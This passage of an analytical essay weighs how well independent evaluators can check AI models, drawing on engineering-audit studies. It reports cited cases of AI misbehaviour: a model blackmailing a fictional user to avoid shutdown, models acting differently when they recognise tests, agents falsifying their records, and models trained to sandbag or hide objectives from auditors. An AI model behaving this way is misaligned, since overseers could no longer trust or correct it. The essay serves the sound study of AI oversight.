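The leading AI companies would need many years to produce 860 major releases between them, and studying rarer failures would require even more. Running thousands of tests on each model doesn't help much, because the tests reveal a lot about that model but each release still provides only one observation of the evaluator's influence. The Virginia Tech study of software checkers had the same weakness.

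Releases from one company also resemble each other, because they share staff, data and training methods. If researchers gave evaluators to some companies and not others, and studied ten releases from each company, a correlation of 0.2 between releases from the same company would multiply the number of releases needed by 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8. Each group would then need about 1,200 releases instead of 430.

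A clean record is less reassuring than it sounds for the same reason. If every release had a 10 per cent chance of causing a disaster, the chance of 30 releases without one would be

0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.04

A company with 30 clean releases can therefore only just rule out a rate near 10 per cent. It would need about 300 to rule out 1 per cent, and by then its newest models would probably be so much more capable than its first that the early releases would be weak evidence about the new ones.

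### Nothing to overrun

Unlike Norway's road agency, AI companies rarely publish cost estimates or completion dates for their projects, so outsiders often can't calculate cost or schedule overruns. When there is a date, missing it may be a good sign. Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra was a complete failure by a road agency's standards, but it may have been one of OpenAI's better decisions of 2026.

The Norwegian results on overruns are therefore among the least useful for AI, especially as larger budgets explain part of them. The warning about baselines applies to AI too, because a company that adds a month to its plans to allow for an evaluation will seem to be on schedule, just as a road project with a bigger budget seems to have controlled its costs.

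The evidence from American weapons programmes is more useful. Their delays came mostly from faults that the tests exposed, and seldom from the testing. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because of what its tests found, which fits that pattern. Researchers could check whether this case is typical by recording the days a company spends waiting for an evaluator separately from the days it spends fixing what the evaluator found.

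### No specification for safe behaviour

An engineer checking a bridge knows what load it has to carry, and the federal engineers who modelled the Florida footbridge agreed closely on the critical force. AI evaluators have no specification that defines safe behaviour in every situation a model might encounter, so they must decide for themselves what to look for and how serious each problem is.

According to Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?*, the AI Security Institute complained in July 2025 that many tests for scheming in AI models lacked hypotheses and control conditions, and that researchers often exaggerated the results. The article describes an Anthropic experiment in which Claude Opus 4 threatened to expose a fictional user's affair to avoid being shut down. The researchers had set out to provoke blackmail and had closed off the model's other options. They defend such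 tests as a way to learn what a model can do in particular circumstances, even if the tests don't show what it will do in ordinary use.

Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very hard to know whether results mean much outside the test setting. *Emerging trends in AI agent evaluation*, by Chen, Rabanser and colleagues, gives the example of a randomised trial by METR in which programmers who used AI tools took longer to finish their tasks, although people had expected the opposite. An evaluator who tested only the tools could have missed the slowdown.

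In both NASA's trial and the Virginia Tech study, separate checkers were good at clearing up problems with the requirements before anyone wrote code. This finding is more relevant to AI because the specification is missing. Outsiders might clear up similar problems by questioning an AI company's definition of acceptable behaviour before training starts.

The results from Gujarat apply best to the parts of AI evaluation that have a clear standard. An auditor can establish whether a company ran the tests it had promised, or whether a safeguard was switched on, much as a technician can measure soot in a chimney. This work depends more on honesty than on insight, so who appoints the auditor should matter a good deal. The appointment may matter less when an evaluator is searching for a fault nobody has thought of.

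### Models that notice the test

A beam carries the same load whether or not an engineer is watching, but AI models can often tell when someone is testing them, and some then act differently.

In a 2025 study by Needham and colleagues, described in The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently*, Claude recognised the purpose of an exchange nearly half the time when asked open-ended questions that gave no hint. Some of the best models even named the benchmark. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that a simple statistical classifier applied to the internals of six models could separate test prompts from ordinary ones in all six. Given one prompt of each kind, it would pick out the test prompt more than 70 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

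A model's awareness of being tested matters only if it changes what the model does. Marius Hobbhahn, who leads Apollo Research, reported in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (2025) that signs of this awareness had risen from 1–2 per cent in Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 20.6 per cent in experimental models. When researchers suppressed the awareness, covert harmful behaviour increased. By contrast, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a 2026 study by Knecht and colleagues in which models that said they were being tested behaved much the same as before. These results may be compatible, because what a model says about a test can differ from what it has registered internally.

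Even a moderate effect can distort a comparison. A model might break its rules in 10 per cent of real tasks, but recognise 60 per cent of tests and behave perfectly in those. An evaluator would then measure a rate of 4 per cent. If the evaluator measures 2 per cent after more training, the model may simply have learned to recognise 80 per cent of tests, while still breaking its rules in 10 per cent of real tasks.

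Tests can also make a model look worse than it is. Abdelnabi and Salem found in *Do LLMs Comply Differently During Tests?* that some models agree to harmful requests more readily when nothing real seems to be at stake. Needham and colleagues found that models too often guess they are being tested, so they may sometimes behave with real users as they would in a test. Mallen thinks there is now fairly strong evidence that current models don't cheat on tasks to serve any goal beyond the task itself.

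*A Calibrated Instrument* mentions an outside evaluator that declined to give an opinion on a model's alignment because the model seemed to have recognised the evaluation. If researchers drop models from a study because they lack a result, they may drop the ones that matter most. The Gujarat researchers would have made the same mistake if they had ignored plants that never filed an audit.

The closest equivalent to Gujarat's surprise backchecks is to read records of a model's ordinary work, which the model is less likely to have treated as a test. One limit is that models can still treat real work as an exercise, as they sometimes did with real targets in the summer's break-ins.

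### Harm before release, and rivals who don't wait

A check just before an AI system is released cannot prevent accidents during its development and testing. Construction has the same problem, as when a Florida footbridge collapsed before it was finished. The engineering case for involving evaluators early therefore mostly applies to AI too.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes earlier work with OpenAI in which, as reinforcement learning progressed, models could come to favour a grader's perceived preferences over users' instructions. Someone who saw only the final version would have missed this trend.

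AI differs from construction in who can get hurt. A bridge under construction endangers its builders and people passing by, but a model in a poorly isolated test can reach a stranger's computer anywhere. Every extra test is another chance for this to happen. A study of outside evaluators should therefore count the accidents that happen during their tests as well as the accidents they prevent.

Competition between companies is harder to account for. A Norwegian road agency has no rival racing to open the same road, but an AI company that waits for an evaluator may lose customers to one that doesn't. This pressure leaves evaluators little time. NPR reports that SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, agreed to examine OpenAI's Astra model in five business days and got four. According to a standard that several evaluators have adopted, an independent evaluation often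 needs at least 20. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, said companies could almost dictate terms because they hold all the bargaining power.

Rivalry also undermines comparisons between companies with evaluators and those without. Two companies each have, say, a 4 per cent chance of a serious accident in a year. One brings in evaluators, who cut its risk to 2 per cent but delay its next model. The other rushes to take advantage of the delay, and its risk rises to 6 per cent. Anyone comparing the two would conclude that evaluators cut the risk by two-thirds, although the expected number of accidents across both companies hasn't changed.

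Comparing companies can also understate the effect of evaluators, because a company without them can learn from its rival's published reports, as Anthropic learned from OpenAI's disclosure in July. If such lessons spread quickly, both companies improve and the evaluators seem to have had no effect.

No AI company wants to be the only one that waits for an independent evaluation, just as none of the cities in Flyvbjerg's account of urban rail wanted to be the first to forecast honestly. A rule that binds every competitor removes the disadvantage of waiting alone, though a national law can't bind companies abroad. The Pentagon also worries about falling behind rivals, yet independent testing has rarely been a major cause of delay in American weapons programmes, which is a mildly encouraging precedent.

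### AI reviewers with the same blind spots

Evaluators increasingly use AI models to read other models' transcripts, as METR and Redwood did at OpenAI. Several studies suggest that different models tend to make the same mistakes.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the errors of more than 350 models. On one set of questions with three wrong answers each, pairs of models that both erred chose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent expected from random guessing. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. When one model marked another's answers, it tended to overrate models weaker than itself, especially those from the same company.

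*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) likewise found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) asked models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to forecast the answers to 568 questions. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters.

Forecasting errors differ from missed faults, and these studies used older models, so the figures may not carry over to evaluation. If they did, an evaluator would catch far fewer of the faults the builder misses. When builder and evaluator each miss 20 per cent of faults, the correlation formula given earlier implies that the evaluator will catch 64 per cent of the builder's misses at a correlation of 0.2 but only 18 per cent at 0.77.

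Knight and Leveson's experiment is probably the engineering result that applies best to AI. Their programmers worked on separate campuses and still made the same mistakes, and two AI companies may share far more than two universities did, including much of their training data. Evaluators can reduce this problem by having people read some randomly chosen transcripts. In the Hugging Face incident, agents falsified parts of their own record in about 7 per cent of transcripts, so a person reading 50 at random would have had a 97 per cent chance of seeing at least one example. But Anthropic's break-ins occurred in about one run in 23,500, and a person would have to read tens of thousands of transcripts to have a similar chance of finding one. For rare faults, evaluators will have to rely on AI models and find some other way to measure what those models miss.

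### Searching for faults that someone planted

Researchers can directly measure what evaluators miss by planting a fault and seeing who finds it. The nearest existing test of AI evaluators is in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (March 2025). Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers, and to conceal that it was doing so. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective or how the researchers had trained it. Three of them found the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). Those three could examine the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only exchange messages with it.

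The result supports evaluators who ask for deeper access, but it comes from only four teams. If access made no difference and one team was going to fail anyway, the chance that it would be the team with the least access was one in four. The exercise also compared kinds of access, not insiders with outsiders or evaluators appointed by different people.

A later exercise went much worse for the investigators. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) gave a team five models, two of which the team's colleagues had trained to hide some of their abilities. After 160 hours, the team had classified only one of the five correctly. It suspected all three harmless models and was confident that only one model was fit for release, but that model was hiding its abilities. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models further, the team classified two correctly.

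A single worked example was enough to bring out the hidden ability in both deceptive models, but the team ran out of time before trying one on the task that would have exposed the second model. This is a reason to doubt that an evaluator can give a useful answer in four days. The exercise was also deliberately hard, because the people who trained the models were trying to fool the team. It involved only one team and a few models, which is too few to estimate a detection rate.

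Human teams can't repeat such a search once they know the answer, so Sheshadri and colleagues used an AI investigator, which starts afresh each time. They gave each of 56 models one of 14 unwanted habits, such as subtly favouring Russia's interests, and trained the models not to confess. The investigator identified the habit in 35.5 per cent of runs using ordinary conversation, and in 58 per cent using the best tool, which generates many varied prompts.

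Tools that look inside the model helped less, and on the models that were hardest to audit, the investigator did worse with nine of the 12 extra tools than with conversation alone. This qualifies the lesson from the four teams, because deeper access seems to help only those who can use it well. The investigator was one of Anthropic's smaller models, so a human expert or a stronger model might have done better.

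Researchers could also use planted faults to test the three views of independence, by giving the same altered model to a company's own staff and to outsiders, with equal time and access. The staff should find more faults if familiarity with the product matters most, while the outsiders should find more, or at least different ones, if fresh eyes matter most.

Such a contest would reveal little about how appointment and pay affect evaluators' honesty, because evaluators don't risk losing a client by reporting a fault that everyone knows is there. To test honesty, researchers would have to include a model with a planted fault in an evaluator's ordinary paid work without warning, much as Gujarat's backchecks surprised auditors. They could then compare evaluators chosen by the company with evaluators assigned at random.

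Planting faults also gives a rough estimate of how many real faults remain. An evaluator who finds 12 of 20 planted faults has a detection rate of 60 per cent. If the evaluator also finds 30 real faults, there were probably about 50 in total, so about 20 remain. The estimate will be too low if real faults are harder to find than planted ones, which seems likely.

OpenAI may be able to learn something similar without planting anything. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says Transluce staff will work on site, reviewing OpenAI's own alignment tests. If Transluce and OpenAI each recorded their findings on the same models before sharing them, the overlap would show how often both miss the same problems.

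### Lotteries, deadlines and logs

AI companies already give evaluators very different amounts of time, and the amount may depend a lot on how risky or urgent a release is. A lottery would help separate the effects of the evaluation from those of risk and urgency. Every release could still get a basic outside check, and the lottery would decide which ones get 20 working days instead of five, or which evaluator from an approved pool does the work.

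Disasters are too rare to serve as the outcome, but a lottery could use a more common one, such as a score for the faults that a separate team finds in the six months after release. Detecting an improvement of half a standard deviation would still take many releases, about 63 in each group, but several companies could reach that number together in a few years. They would probably refuse to include their most dangerous models in the lottery, so the results would apply mainly to less dangerous ones.

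Legislators could test whether audits reduce serious incidents by randomly choosing which developers must start them in one year and which in the next. Comparing Illinois, which will require audits from 2028, with a neighbouring state would not work, because companies sell the same models in both. Suppose serious incidents fell from 20 to 12 in the early group's first audited year, and from 18 to 15 in the group still waiting. The early group's additional drop of five would be the estimated effect of the audits. With counts this small, chance could easily produce that difference, so the study would need many developers or several years. Both groups would also need the same rules for reporting incidents, because otherwise detection bias would distort the comparison.

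A log of decisions is the easiest of these ideas to carry out. Before an evaluator reports, the company would record when it plans to release the model, which safeguards it will use and how likely it is to go ahead with the release, and would give a copy to someone outside the company. After reading the report, it would record what it had changed and why. Norway's road planners already log every change that affects a project's cost. Apollo's proposed assessments of training runs would cover similar information.

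Such a log would supply the missing comparison, but it could still be misleading. A company might record a careless plan so that it would later appear to take advice. Or it might fix the plan's faults early because it expected a strict evaluator, and have nothing left to change. Combining the log with a lottery would help with the second problem. Suppose the company knew beforehand which releases would get the longer review. If its first plans for those releases were consistently more careful, the difference would be an effect of the evaluator that a list of findings could not show.
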